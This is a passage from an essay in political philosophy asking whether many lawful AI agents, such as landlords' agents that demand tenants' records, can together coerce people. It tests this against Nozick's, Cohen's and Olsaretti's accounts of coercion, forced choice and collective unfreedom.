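# Structural coercion without an identifiable coercer in a society of AI agents

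## The question, and an example to test it on

Coercion, in the ordinary sense, is something one party does to another, as when a robber or a police officer uses force or threats to control what someone does. Structural coercion is a disputed extension of that idea, in which the combined result of many separate choices can coerce people even if no single person or organisation does. The dispute goes back to Karl Marx's claim that workers under capitalism have to work for the owners of capital, whichever employer they choose. People and companies have now begun to let AI systems search, bargain and make contracts for them. Many such systems, each acting lawfully for its own side, could together leave people with no acceptable choice even if none of them threatens anybody. Would that be coercion? And whether or not it is, what kind of rule could deal with it?

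Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that almost all theorists assume coercion must come from a person or group, not from circumstances alone. But Scott Anderson, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, lists among the open questions in the debate about work whether coercion is always the act of particular agents or can sometimes arise from a social structure without anyone intending it.

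### Agents, principals and the rule against threats

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching, bargaining or making contracts. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. These terms come from the law of agency, as do the standards for judging an agent's conduct. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests negotiating agents against five duties that a human agent owes a principal under American law: loyalty, staying within the authority granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. The simulated negotiations cover 18 kinds of dealing, and in 13 of them the other side is an institution's agent, such as an insurer's or a landlord's.

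An agent owes these duties mainly to its principal. A landlord's agent owes loyalty to the landlord and much less to the household on the other side. The AI company Anthropic says in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. That seems right for a single negotiation. But an agent can fully meet these standards while asking for terms that leave the household with no acceptable alternative once most other agents ask for them too.

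Markets with agents on both sides already exist on a small scale. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, calls them agentic markets. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. The participants were volunteers trading snowboards and ping-pong balls, so we can learn little from the experiment about how agents would treat someone who needs a home. But one result does carry over from parallel runs in which the company gave some people a weaker model. Those people got worse prices without noticing. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was, so people can end up worse off in such a market without anyone threatening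 them.

Still, threats are the obvious thing to forbid. Provisionally, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob has delegated some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. She has no other reason to run them. If the threat works, Bob loses the market; if it fails and she carries it out, she has wasted $100 to make Bob worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect more threats like this. Giving agents the ability to bind themselves to a course of action helps them cooperate, but it also makes their threats credible. A commitment may be believable only if no human can cancel it, which rewards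 people for delegating more.

Oesterheld and colleagues try to deflect the harm by giving Bob's agent a surrogate goal, something extra to care about. For example, the agent might mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if she does burn it, Bob is unharmed. This is a clever remedy, but it only works when someone makes a threat.

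A rule against threats is also attractive because a supervisor can check it by reading messages. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) already bar the use of its services for threats and intimidation. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) gives an example of a finer test. A reader labels a message from one driving agent to another as a threat if it communicates, "If you do not change, I will make your bargaining situation worse." A demand to lower a claim "or we will raise ours further" counts as a threat, but a message that merely describes a consequence imposed by the bargaining mechanism does not. This is a sensible way to sort messages, though by design it leaves out any pressure that comes from the set-up and not from the speaker.

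### Nozick's account of coercion

The idea that coercion works through threats owes most of its influence to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Anderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy boils the account down to six conditions. Slightly reworded, A coerces B if and only if:

1. A aims to keep B from doing some action.
2. A communicates a claim to B.
3. According to that claim, if B does the action, A will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to B than not doing it.
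4. B finds the claim credible.
5. B does not do the action.
6. Part of B's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

In the clear case, a gunman tells a passer-by to hand over her wallet or be shot. He wants to stop her from keeping it, he says what will happen if she does, she believes him, and she gives it up for that reason. If she thought the gun was a toy and gave him the wallet out of pity, condition 6 would fail, and on this account he would only have attempted coercion.

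But the list is too broad. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson imagines owning a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* that you badly want. He sets a steep price and won't take less. He has made a demand and attached an unwelcome consequence to refusing it, and you may well pay to avoid that consequence. Almost nobody would call this coercion, so the list must be missing something that separates the bookseller from the gunman.

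The usual answer is to compare the proposal with a baseline situation. A threat would make the recipient worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and an offer would not. To apply the test, we compare whichever outcome the recipient likes less, that of complying or of refusing, with the baseline. The passer-by's worse outcome is keeping her wallet and being shot. People normally keep their wallets and don't get shot, so this proposal is a threat. The book buyer's worse outcome is going home without the book, which leaves him no worse off than before, so his is an offer, even though the book is expensive.

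Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer now depends on the choice of baseline, and Nozick saw at least two candidates. His phrase "normal or natural or expected course of events" can mean what usually happens (a statistical baseline) or what morally ought to happen (a moral one). The two give different results in his own example, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave does him some service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which gives the right verdict here, but critics have objected to letting a preference decide the matter.

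Anderson's own complaint is that Nozick's conditions describe in some detail how the victim's reasons change, but hardly cover the power that lets one party change them. For Anderson, coercion originates in an agent with the necessary powers and intentions, so without such an agent there is no potential to coerce. This matters for structural coercion because many uncoordinated choices might coerce someone if coercion mostly depends on what happens to the victim's options, but not if it mostly depends on somebody's power and purpose.

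### A thousand households and fifty landlords

Suppose 1,000 households in a town must rent. Fifty landlords own 20 flats each, so there is one flat for each household. Each landlord has its own AI agent, which sets the lease terms. Forty-nine of the agents independently decide to let only to households that give them continuous access to their bank and message records. The remaining agent does not require this. The condition is legal, and nobody threatens anyone.

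The town is invented, and its details rule out easy answers. The agents do not consult one another, so the landlords are not an ordinary cartel. The condition is lawful, so a tenant can't simply report a breach. One landlord does not set the condition, so a defender of the market can truthfully say that flats without it exist. There are 20 of these flats, and 980 with the condition. Giving every household its own search agent might help some find the 20 flats faster, but it would not increase the number available.

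None of the 49 agents would break a rule against threats. If the household refuses to give one of them its records, it gets no flat from that landlord. It had no flat from that landlord before it enquired, so by the statistical baseline the agent has made it an offer. The moral baseline gives the same result unless the household has a right to rent without the condition, which is one of the things in dispute. Suppose instead that the agent said that, unless the household handed over its records, it would tell other landlords that the household doesn't pay its rent. That would be a threat on any reading, because the household would end up worse off than if it had never enquired.

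The household is plainly worse off than it would have been in the same town a year earlier, when, we can suppose, no landlord asked for records. Yet nobody proposed that change to it, and no single landlord could have undone it. If one of the 49 dropped the condition, there would be 40 open flats instead of 20, and 960 households would still have to accept the condition. The statistical baseline also moves with time, because after a few years tenants expect the request and it becomes part of the normal course of events, much as the beatings did in Nozick's example. Nozick could appeal to the moral baseline instead, because beating a slave is wrong whatever the custom. The tenant can do the same only if she can show that the condition wrongs her.

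Two other provisions in OpenAI's policies are closer to this case than the ban on threats. One requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in housing. The other forbids attempts to aggregate or monitor people's private information without their authorisation. It isn't clear that either helps, because a landlord can review and approve its agent's condition, and a household that signs the lease has given its authorisation. Deciding whether that signature should count is a large part of deciding whether the case involves coercion. OpenAI also bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which might stop some uses of the records but would leave the condition in the lease.

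### Four complaints

A tenant who has signed for one of the 980 flats could state her grievance in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

"I was forced" means that she had no acceptable alternative. This can be true without a culprit, as when a flood forces a family out of its house. To assess the claim, we need to know what else she could have done and how bad that would have been, not what any landlord intended.

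If she says "I was coerced," she is also claiming, on Nozick's account, that someone threatened her and that she gave in because of the threat. She can't point to a threat, so to use the word she has to argue either that coercion doesn't need one or that 49 lawful conditions together are equivalent to one.

"I am dominated" means that she is subject to someone's power to interfere in her life and does not control that power. This complaint begins once she has moved in, because her landlord's agent can now read her messages every night. Even if the agent never acts on anything it reads, she lives with the possibility that it could. She could make this complaint about her own landlord even if no other landlord in town had copied the condition, although people would then tell her to move.

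"I am treated unjustly" means that the terms, or the rules that allow them, are wrong. A tenant with several good alternatives might still say this, and she might direct the complaint at the legislature instead of her landlord. Coercion can also occur without injustice. Kiener notes that on some accounts a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, even if the order is legitimate. Other accounts define coercion as wrongful, so that only illegitimate proposals coerce. On those accounts, the tenant has to establish some wrong before she can establish coercion.

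### Why the label matters

Whether the tenant's situation is coercive, and not just bad, matters partly because coercion undermines consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion*, Anderson points out that contracts and waivers made under coercion count as void. If the households were coerced in that sense, 980 landlord-tenant agreements are in doubt, and the agents are reading private messages without valid permission.

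Whether she was coerced also affects how much we blame her. Her message records contain other people's messages, perhaps a friend's account of an illness, so she exposed the friend by handing them over. We would judge her less harshly if she was coerced than if she did it for a small discount.

Calling something coercion can also affect who owes a remedy. In his work on global poverty, Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries coercively impose an unfair economic order rather than merely benefiting from it, and that this strengthens the case for making them reform it and even pay compensation. Kok-Chor Tan replies that the coercion claim is redundant, since there is already an obligation to relieve severe deprivation. One could make a similar reply about the rental town. If the state already owes everyone a home in which they can keep their correspondence private, it owes the tenants something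 whether or not anybody coerced them. It's less clear that the landlords would owe them anything on that basis.

One verdict may not serve all these purposes. Kiener describes someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat may well wrongfully interfere with you, but it would hardly excuse the killing, and it may also be too slight to invalidate your consent to a contract. Some theorists conclude that there are several related concepts of coercion with different conditions, rather than a single one. Anyone judging the tenant's claim should therefore ask what she wants from it, because she may need to show something different to get out of the lease than to get damages.

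The first question is whether she was forced, because if she had a decent alternative, most of the case for coercion fails. The second is whether the 20 open flats count as an alternative. Any one household might get one if it tried, but the thousand can't all do so, a structure that G. A. Cohen analysed in the case of wage labour. Once those points are settled, the next questions are whether lawful choices can add up to coercion, which Nozick's 1974 argument about rights appears to rule out, and whether the coercer could be the landlords jointly, the state, or no one. Evidence from real markets run by software follows, covering pricing and the screening of applicants. The choice of rules depends on all of this, since a rule applied to each agent separately would reveal nothing wrong in the town.

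## Judging whether a person is forced: what counts as an acceptable alternative

An old reply to Marx's claim that workers are forced into wage labour is that a worker who doesn't want a job can beg or starve instead. The reply shows that being forced can't mean having nothing else one could do, even if it sounds like a debating trick. Someone held at gunpoint, for example, can still refuse to hand over her wallet.

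G. A. Cohen answered the reply in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He pointed out that when people say they had no other choice, they usually mean they had no other choice worth considering. Someone can have several terrible alternatives and still be forced, because none of them is acceptable. In the ordinary sense, a person who is forced to do something also chooses to do it, so they must have had an alternative. The worker's freedom to starve therefore doesn't refute Marx. Similarly, a household in the rental town could refuse every lease and sleep in its car, but that doesn't show that it isn't forced to sign one.

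### Cohen's test

Everything now depends on the word "acceptable", and later in the article Cohen proposes a test for it. Suppose someone does A and could have done B instead. B is not an acceptable alternative to A if:

1. B is worse than A, and
2. B is particularly bad.

She is forced to do A if this is true of everything else she could do.

An alternative, B, isn't unacceptable just because it is worse than the option chosen. If it were, someone with two good job offers who took the better one would be forced to take it. A rational person always picks the option she thinks best, so she would be forced in everything she did. It isn't enough that B is bad, either. Suppose a man in a burning building can jump or stay, and will probably die either way. If only badness counted, he would be forced to jump and also forced to stay.

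David Zimmerman's 1981 article *Coercive Wage Offers*, which happens to share its title with Anderson's piece, uses a single threshold instead. For Zimmerman, P coerces Q into doing A only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n

where T is the consequence that P threatens, u measures how good an outcome is for Q, and n is the threshold. "Your money or your life" passes easily. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not. But the difference between two outcomes can also be large because one of them is wonderful, so Zimmerman needs a further condition, that the proposal leaves Q considerably worse off than some baseline. Cohen's test asks directly whether the alternative is bad, so it avoids the problem of the moving baseline.

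If the passer-by refuses, the gun might misfire, and she would keep both her wallet and her life, which is better than anything she can get by complying. But nobody would say that this possibility means she isn't forced. Cohen therefore judges an alternative by its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability, rather than by its best possible outcome.

### Tannenbaum's objection

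Expected value also matters because of an objection Cohen credits to Chaim Tannenbaum. Cohen had argued that many workers do have a way out of selling their labour, since some people who start with almost nothing save up and open a shop. Tannenbaum objected that trying to get out has risks and drawbacks. The worker may fail and be left with neither his savings nor his old job. The attempt itself therefore has to be acceptable, including the chance that it fails. A worker whose shop would have flourished may still have been forced to keep his job if opening the shop was a reckless gamble given everything he could have known.

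*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) also considers how much trouble an alternative involves. If your AI assistant refuses on ethical grounds to order meat for you, the paper argues, it does not coerce you as long as you can use another assistant or buy the meat yourself "without much ado". With meat, you usually can. A household that has to spend a month looking for the one landlord who doesn't want its records has no such easy alternative, and its search may fail.

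In Cohen's account, a claim that someone is forced refers to two times, the moment at which she is forced and the period over which she has to do the thing. A worker with no savings may be forced today to work for wages this month but not forced today to do so for the next ten years, because he could train or save in the meantime. Someone who could have escaped at 20 may also have no way out at 45. Pointing to the chance she had at 20 does not rebut her complaint at 45, though that chance may affect how much sympathy she gets.

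### Having no alternative, and acting for that reason

Serena Olsaretti uses a similar idea to define voluntary choice. According to Iwao Hirose's review of her book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* (2004), she considers a choice non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if the person makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard. Olsaretti argues from this definition that being free isn't enough to make a choice voluntary, and that some non-voluntary choices are not coerced.

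Two of her examples, which Colburn (2008) retells in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, show that freedom and voluntariness don't always go together. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way, so she stays. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city with an impenetrable fence around it and is perfectly happy there. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying.

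Some of the thousand households will be like Wendy. A household that doesn't care who reads its messages, and would have picked the same flat if every landlord in town had dropped the condition, signs voluntarily on Olsaretti's account, though by Cohen's test it had no acceptable alternative. Both descriptions are accurate, but a tenant who wants to get out of her lease because she signed it under pressure should expect to be asked whether she signed because of that pressure.

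Whether an act is voluntary depends on the person's reasons, so it also depends on her beliefs. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because she believes the robber's gun is loaded, when it is actually empty. She has an acceptable alternative, but she acts because she thinks she has none, so her act is non-voluntary. A second manager, Grace, wrongly believes the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though she would have been shot if she had refused. Olsaretti's later wording, as quoted in Bornschein's *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022), allows for this by referring to the alternatives "which the chooser believes she faces". A tenant whose search agent failed to list the 20 open flats could be in Hilda's position, and a better search agent would help her without adding any flats.

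Colburn would also count an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing, or people whose well-being she treats as her own. Otherwise a strong swimmer who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby would act non-voluntarily, since leaving the baby to die is morally unacceptable. Olsaretti, in a reply to *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts his point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of an option should count. Suppose a tenant in the town refuses to sign because her messages contain a friend's medical secrets, and she ends up without a home. On Olsaretti's view, she may have been forced to go without one, because exposing her friend was not an acceptable alternative. Colburn would agree only if she treats her friend's well-being as her own.

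The tenant could choose among 49 landlords with the condition, and if she picked a flat with a balcony because she likes balconies, she picked that flat voluntarily. But choosing a flat is different from choosing to rent under the condition. Her complaint is that she had to accept the condition, so a landlord doesn't answer it by pointing out how much choice she had. Zimmerman makes a similar point about a highwayman's victim. Once the gun is out, the victim does what he most wants, but his grievance is that he has to choose between his money and his life at all.

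We therefore need to say exactly what the tenant was forced to do. She was forced to rent from some landlord, though not a particular one, but so is everyone who needs a home and can't buy one, including people with kind landlords and cheap flats. That shouldn't be enough to undo a contract, because, as Bornschein shows, a rule against enforcing any agreement made for lack of an acceptable alternative would cover nearly every agreement that very poor people make, and nobody would lend to them. The narrower claim worth testing is that she was forced to hand over her records to have a home.

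### Natural obstacles

Cohen held that people can be forced without anyone forcing them, and his test makes no reference to a person who does the forcing. Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument in an essay reprinted in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988). In his example, a man comes to a fork in the road. In one version, someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. In the other, nobody is there, but he can see that the snow will come down by itself if he goes left. In both versions he goes right because he wants to live. Frankfurt finds no basis for saying that he acts more freely in one case than in the other.

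This seems right, so the tenant doesn't have to name a landlord who forced her. (Nozick would still say that she signed voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights, but that is a separate argument.) The rest of Frankfurt's account is harder to adopt. He thinks a person loses her freedom only if she acts on a desire that she can't resist and doesn't want to be moved by. Someone who hands over her wallet because she calmly judges that to be wisest is under duress, in his terms, but still makes her own decision. The same would be true of most tenants who sign a lease after comparing their options, so they could count as forced under Cohen's test but not as coerced under Frankfurt's.

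A person can be forced without anyone having done wrong. Bornschein recounts an example by Gordon Barnes in which a traveller lost in the desert meets someone who knows the way out and offers to lead him. The traveller has no acceptable alternative to following, and the guide has done him only good. Olsaretti replies that the case would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because his terms would then contribute to making the choice a forced one. Bornschein doubts even that, since the guide didn't get the traveller lost. Whoever is right, the traveller is forced to accept help in both versions.

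### The sums for one household

We can illustrate the test with invented numbers for one household in the rental town. An open flat is worth 80 points to the household, a flat with the condition is worth 50, and having no home is worth 5. Anything below 30 counts as particularly bad.

The household could sign today, which is worth 50. It could go without a home, which is worth 5 and is both worse than signing and particularly bad. Or it could hold out, which means looking for an open flat and refusing the condition even if it finds none. If all 1,000 households want one of the 20 open flats and have equal chances, this household has a 2 per cent chance of getting one. An open flat is worth 80, so holding out is then worth 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.5. That is also worse than signing and particularly bad, so the household is forced to sign.

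The household isn't forced to sign today, provided that a flat with the condition will still be there in a month. It could search for a month and accept the condition only if it finds no flat without it. If a month of storage fees and borrowed beds takes off 5 points, this plan is worth 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 50 − 5 = 45.6, which is acceptable. But the household is forced to sign sooner or later unless it gets lucky. A landlord who points out that it could have kept looking has rebutted only the claim that it was forced to sign today.

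Here is what happens to the longer-term claim when we change the numbers:

| Situation | Holding out | Signing | Forced to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 households want an open flat | 6.5 | 50 | Yes |
| Only 50 want one, so the chance is 40% | 35 | 50 | No |
| Only 50 want one, but searching costs 10 points | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| All 1,000 want one, but those who fail get a decent room worth 35 | 35.9 | 50 | No |
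| All 1,000 want one, and the lease is so intrusive that it is worth 4 | 6.5 | 4 | No |

If only 50 households want an open flat, signing is still the better choice, and a sensible household will probably sign. But it isn't forced to, because holding out is no longer particularly bad. A purely relative test would miss this. The landlords haven't changed anything. The household's chances improved because fewer others were looking, and Cohen's example of people in a locked room isolates this feature. If we deduct 10 points for searching, the household is forced again, as we would expect from Tannenbaum's objection.

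The decent room example shows that someone other than the landlords can change whether a household is forced. If the town guarantees a tolerable place to stay, no household is forced to give up its records, even if all 49 agents keep asking for them.

Once the intrusive lease is worse than holding out, the household is not forced to sign it. This verdict looks absurd at first because it seems to let the landlords avoid blame by making their terms worse. But the household is still forced to choose between a ruinous lease and probable homelessness, and a tenant in that position should describe her complaint in those terms.

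A more serious worry is that the table treats holding out with a 40 per cent chance as acceptable, even though the household will probably end up homeless. Colburn suggests that an option is unacceptable when it involves a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear, and a 60 per cent risk of homelessness could well be such a loss. We can account for this by giving homelessness a much lower value. At −40 instead of 5, holding out with a 40 per cent chance is worth only 8, and the household again counts as forced. The verdict can therefore depend on the value given to homelessness, which nobody knows how to measure.

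### Whose standard of "bad"?

The line at 30 points was arbitrary too. If we put it at 6, holding out is no longer particularly bad even when all 1,000 households are looking, and nobody in town is forced to sign. Cohen admits that his test is indeterminate here. It doesn't specify whether to measure badness by the person's own tastes or by some objective standard.

Judging alternatives by a person's own tastes can give absurd results. Colburn describes someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. By his own standard he has no acceptable alternative to the champagne at a party, so he isn't responsible for drinking it. Olsaretti prefers an objective standard partly for this reason, and according to Bornschein she gives going without basic needs such as food, water and shelter as an example of an unacceptable alternative. But an objective standard can also misjudge a person's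 options. It might count a camper van as inadequate housing, even for a retired couple who would happily live in theirs.

Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, rejects the idea that whether someone is forced depends on whether her alternatives are acceptable. He argues first that an option someone has taken must have been acceptable, since she accepted it. This argument fails because the test is about the alternatives to the option she took. His better argument is that acceptability comes in degrees, and calling some needs "basic" doesn't settle where to draw the line. Zimmerman has the same difficulty with the threat "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", and says his intuitions are unclear, "which is probably as it should be".

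Even a scale with no natural dividing line can have clear cases at its ends. By any reasonable standard, sleeping in a doorway in January is unacceptable and living in a slightly smaller flat is acceptable. For the cases in between, the standard can reasonably depend on its purpose. A rule for a whole town needs a standard that officials can check without asking about each tenant's tastes, such as a secure, heated room within reach of work. Someone deciding how much to blame one tenant for exposing her friend's messages can look more closely at her. Frankfurt's example of a person with a pathological terror of bees, who can't help giving in to the threat of a sting that most people would put up with, is a good reason to take her own fears into account.

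## Counting how many people could leave at once: Cohen's collective unfreedom

While few households in the rental town are looking for an open flat, a landlord can truthfully tell any tenant who complains that she could have rented without the condition. The same is true of each of the thousand households, but they couldn't all have rented without it.

Cohen noticed the same pattern in arguments about workers who could supposedly rise out of their class, and in his 1983 article he illustrated it with an imagined locked room.

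### The locked room

Ten people are in a room. The only way out is a locked door, and a single heavy key lies on the floor, nearer to some than to others. Any of them could carry the key to the door and, with some effort, open it. But a jailer has fitted the door with sensors that let only one person through. The door then closes, and nobody still inside can open it again. Whatever happens, at least nine people will stay in the room.

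Suppose nobody tries to leave, perhaps because the room is comfortable, or they are lazy, or each wrongly expects the others to get in the way. The reason doesn't matter, as long as nobody would interfere if one of them tried. Any one of the ten would then get out if she tried, because the other nine aren't going to touch the key. So all ten are free to leave, and none is forced to stay, even though at least nine of them are bound to stay.

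In a second version there are two doors and two keys. One person leaves, and the others sit still as before. At least eight people must now stay, but each of the nine remaining is free to go because nobody is using the other door. In both versions, people are individually free because nobody is trying to use an available exit.

Each person has this freedom only as long as the others don't use theirs, and once the last available exit closes, everyone still inside loses it. Cohen calls the group's situation collective unfreedom. To show that this unfreedom is real, he supposes that the ten care about one another and that none of them wants to leave without the rest. If they asked the jailer to let them go, he could hardly reply that they are already free, although each of them is. Their solidarity didn't create the limit on how many can leave, so they must have been collectively unfree before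 they felt it.

### Two arguments about workers

For workers, the main exits Cohen has in mind are small businesses. He makes two claims, which he meant to apply to Britain in his own time:

1. There are more exits from the working class than there are workers trying to leave it, so each worker is individually free to leave.
2. There are very few exits and very many workers, so workers are collectively unfree to leave.

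Cohen thought both claims were true, though people on the right tend to like the first and reject the second, and people on the left do the reverse.

As evidence for the first claim, Cohen pointed to people who start with almost nothing and open a shop, including immigrants to Britain who kept theirs open for very long hours. Other workers with at least as many resources could have done the same, but most weren't trying. University lecture notes on the article, *G. A. Cohen "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom"*, list several reasons why workers don't use the exits open to them. Leaving is hard work. People who grew up as workers may find it difficult to be anything else. And some don't want to become employers and impose on others the hardships they have known.

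Many workers also lack the skills to run a business, but Cohen argues that this doesn't refute the first claim, because lacking the ability to do something is different from lacking the freedom to do it. He is free to swim the English Channel even though he can't, while a champion swimmer in prison is able to swim it but isn't free to. Lack of ability makes someone unfree only if other people caused it. For example, the ten would not be free to leave if the jailer had starved them until none of them could lift the key.

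### The definition and the measure

By Cohen's definition, a group is collectively unfree to do something if it is impossible for all its members to do it. He also says what it takes for one person to share in this unfreedom. She must belong to a group of n people such that, for some number m smaller than n:

1. no more than m of them can do the thing together, and
2. whichever m of them do it, the remaining n − m are then unfree to do it.

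Collective unfreedom comes in degrees, and Cohen measures it by the ratio m/n, here called the exit ratio. A smaller ratio means greater unfreedom. The ratio is 0.1 in the room with one door and 0.2 in the room with two. The concept is most useful when more people are individually free to do something than can do it together. If the door opened only to one particular man's fingerprint, the other nine would be locked in, and we wouldn't need a special term to say so.

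How much collective unfreedom matters depends on the ratio and on how important or desirable the action is. Those who stay in the working class have to put themselves under someone else's control to live, which is why Cohen minds that workers can't all leave it.

The definition doesn't cover what a group could do by acting together. The working class might be able to overthrow capitalism that way, though no worker could do it alone. That freedom would belong to the group as a whole, and wouldn't make it easier for all the workers to open shops.

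### The exit ratio in the rental town

In the town, 20 of the 1,000 households can avoid the condition, so the exit ratio is 0.02. Suppose 12 households apply for open flats on the day letting begins. Eight open flats are left, and any one of the other 988 households would get a flat if it applied. Each of the 988 is individually free to avoid the condition, although the thousand are collectively unfree to do so.

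Now suppose that all 1,000 apply at once. Twenty succeed, and the other 980 can either hand over their records or go without a home. By the test of acceptable alternatives, each of the 980 is forced to accept the condition, even though no landlord has changed a lease.

The numbers used earlier for a single household show what happens in between. An open flat was worth 80 points, having no home was worth 5, and anything below 30 was particularly bad. If k households apply, counting the household itself, and k is more than 20, its chance of success is 20/k. Applying for an open flat and refusing the condition if it fails is then worth

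80 × 20/k + 5 × (1 − 20/k) = 5 + 1,500/k.

| Households applying | Chance of an open flat | Value of holding out | Position of each applicant | Exit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | 80 | Free to avoid the condition | 0.02 |
| 20 | 100% | 80 | Free to avoid the condition | 0.02 |
| 40 | 50% | 42.5 | May fail, but is not forced to accept | 0.02 |
| 61 | 33% | 29.6 | Forced to accept unless it gets lucky | 0.02 |
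| 1,000 | 2% | 6.5 | Forced to accept unless it gets lucky | 0.02 |

The switch at 61 applicants depends on invented values and would move if we changed them. The exit ratio in the last column depends only on how many flats are open and how many households need a home. To judge a single tenant's claim, we need to know how many others were applying when she signed. The exit ratio is a better guide for drafting a rule for the town, because the number of applicants can change in a morning.

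### Agents that never stop looking

Workers leave exits unused mostly for human reasons, such as getting tired or being unable to picture another life. A search agent doesn't get tired, and it can check the listings every minute and apply as soon as a flat appears. Cohen was writing about shopkeepers, so what follows is an inference from his argument.

Suppose every household has such an agent and tells it to avoid the condition if it can. The agents apply for all 20 open flats at once, so no exit stays unused. When searching was tedious, each of the other 980 households was free to avoid the condition because there were unused exits. They have now lost that individual freedom, even though the agents did what their principals wanted.

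The loss is odd because the number of households living without the condition hasn't changed. There is exactly one flat per household, so when only 12 households applied, the eight remaining open flats would eventually have gone to people who didn't much care. With the agents, all 20 go to households that wanted them, which is arguably an improvement. The other 980 households have lost an opportunity they weren't using.

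That opportunity still had some value as insurance, because a tenant who doesn't mind the condition in spring may mind it very much in autumn, when a friend starts writing to her about an illness. Landlords also lose a defence when the opportunity disappears. A landlord could truthfully tell any single tenant "you could have rented elsewhere" while eight open flats had no takers, but once the agents have taken all 20, this is false for everyone who didn't get one.

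The inference depends on how many households want to avoid the condition. If only 15 do, five of the 20 open flats will stay unclaimed, however tireless the agents are. The inference also assumes that landlords don't respond. A defender of the market could say that a thousand applications for 20 flats would reveal demand that was hidden while most tenants kept quiet, and that some landlords would drop the condition to attract these tenants. This could well happen in a town with 200 empty flats. It is less likely where the 49 landlords fill every flat anyway, because they lose nothing by keeping the condition.

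### Is every shortage a kind of unfreedom?

Cohen discusses a hotel with 100 guests that offers a coach trip to the first 40 who apply. Only 30 want to go. By his definition the guests are collectively unfree to go on the trip, which sounds absurd because everyone who wanted a seat got one. He considers their unfreedom real but trivial. If all 100 had wanted to go, we would readily say that they weren't all free to, and what people are free to do doesn't depend on what they want. Someone with no wish to travel is still unfree to go abroad if the government takes away her passport.

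A shortage of one kind of job can also be harmless. A city may need only 500 bus conductors, so its residents can't all be bus conductors, but those who don't get the job can find others that are about as good. The lecture notes on Cohen's article use Harvard as an example. Each qualified applicant may be free to get in while the whole pool is not, and this does little harm because there are other good universities.

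These cases suggest that we should be careful about which action we count. If we counted how many households could live in one particular street, nearly every street would have a tiny exit ratio. The tenant's complaint is about having to hand over her records to have a home. If there were 2,000 open flats in the next town, within commuting distance, the shortage in her own town would matter about as little as the shortage of places at Harvard.

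John Gray, who thinks capitalist institutions do most for freedom, distinguishes three of Cohen's claims in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (Gray, 1988). They are that private property makes workers unfree, that workers are collectively unfree, and that they are forced to sell their labour. Gray objects to the claim of collective unfreedom by arguing that telephone subscribers can't all make calls at the same time, but we don't usually think the telephone system makes them unfree.

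Cohen could answer as he did about the coach, but the telephone exchange also differs from his room in timing. Suppose an exchange with 1,000 subscribers can carry 100 calls at once, so that its exit ratio at any moment is 0.1. If each call lasts ten minutes, the exchange can carry 14,400 calls a day, and everyone can make several. The door in Cohen's room, by contrast, closes for good. An exit ratio therefore means little without a stated period. Taking turns works well for telephone calls but badly for homes, because people need somewhere to live every night.

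### Are the individuals really free?

George Brenkert challenged a different step in Cohen's argument, the inference that each worker is free to leave the working class because there are more routes out than workers trying to leave. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) restated and defended the argument.

It seems reasonable to accept that each worker in Cohen's example is free, even though that freedom vanishes when other people use theirs. Such a freedom may not seem worth much, but many ordinary freedoms are like this. I am free to sit on an empty park bench, even though you could have got there first. If we refused to call this freedom, we would have to say that nobody is free to sit on a public bench. It also seems reasonable to add, as Cohen does, that calling each worker free leaves out something important about their situation.

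Douglas Ehring thinks Cohen hasn't shown even that much. In *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (1989), he distinguishes leaving for a while from leaving for good. In his example, a prisoner can stay in prison, which is certain to be worth 10, or work hard and save to earn six months outside. He has a 5 per cent chance of doing well outside and being picked in a lottery for permanent release, which is worth 50. Otherwise he goes back to prison, which is worth 5, and has to work and save for another year before he can try again. Entering the scheme is worth 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25.

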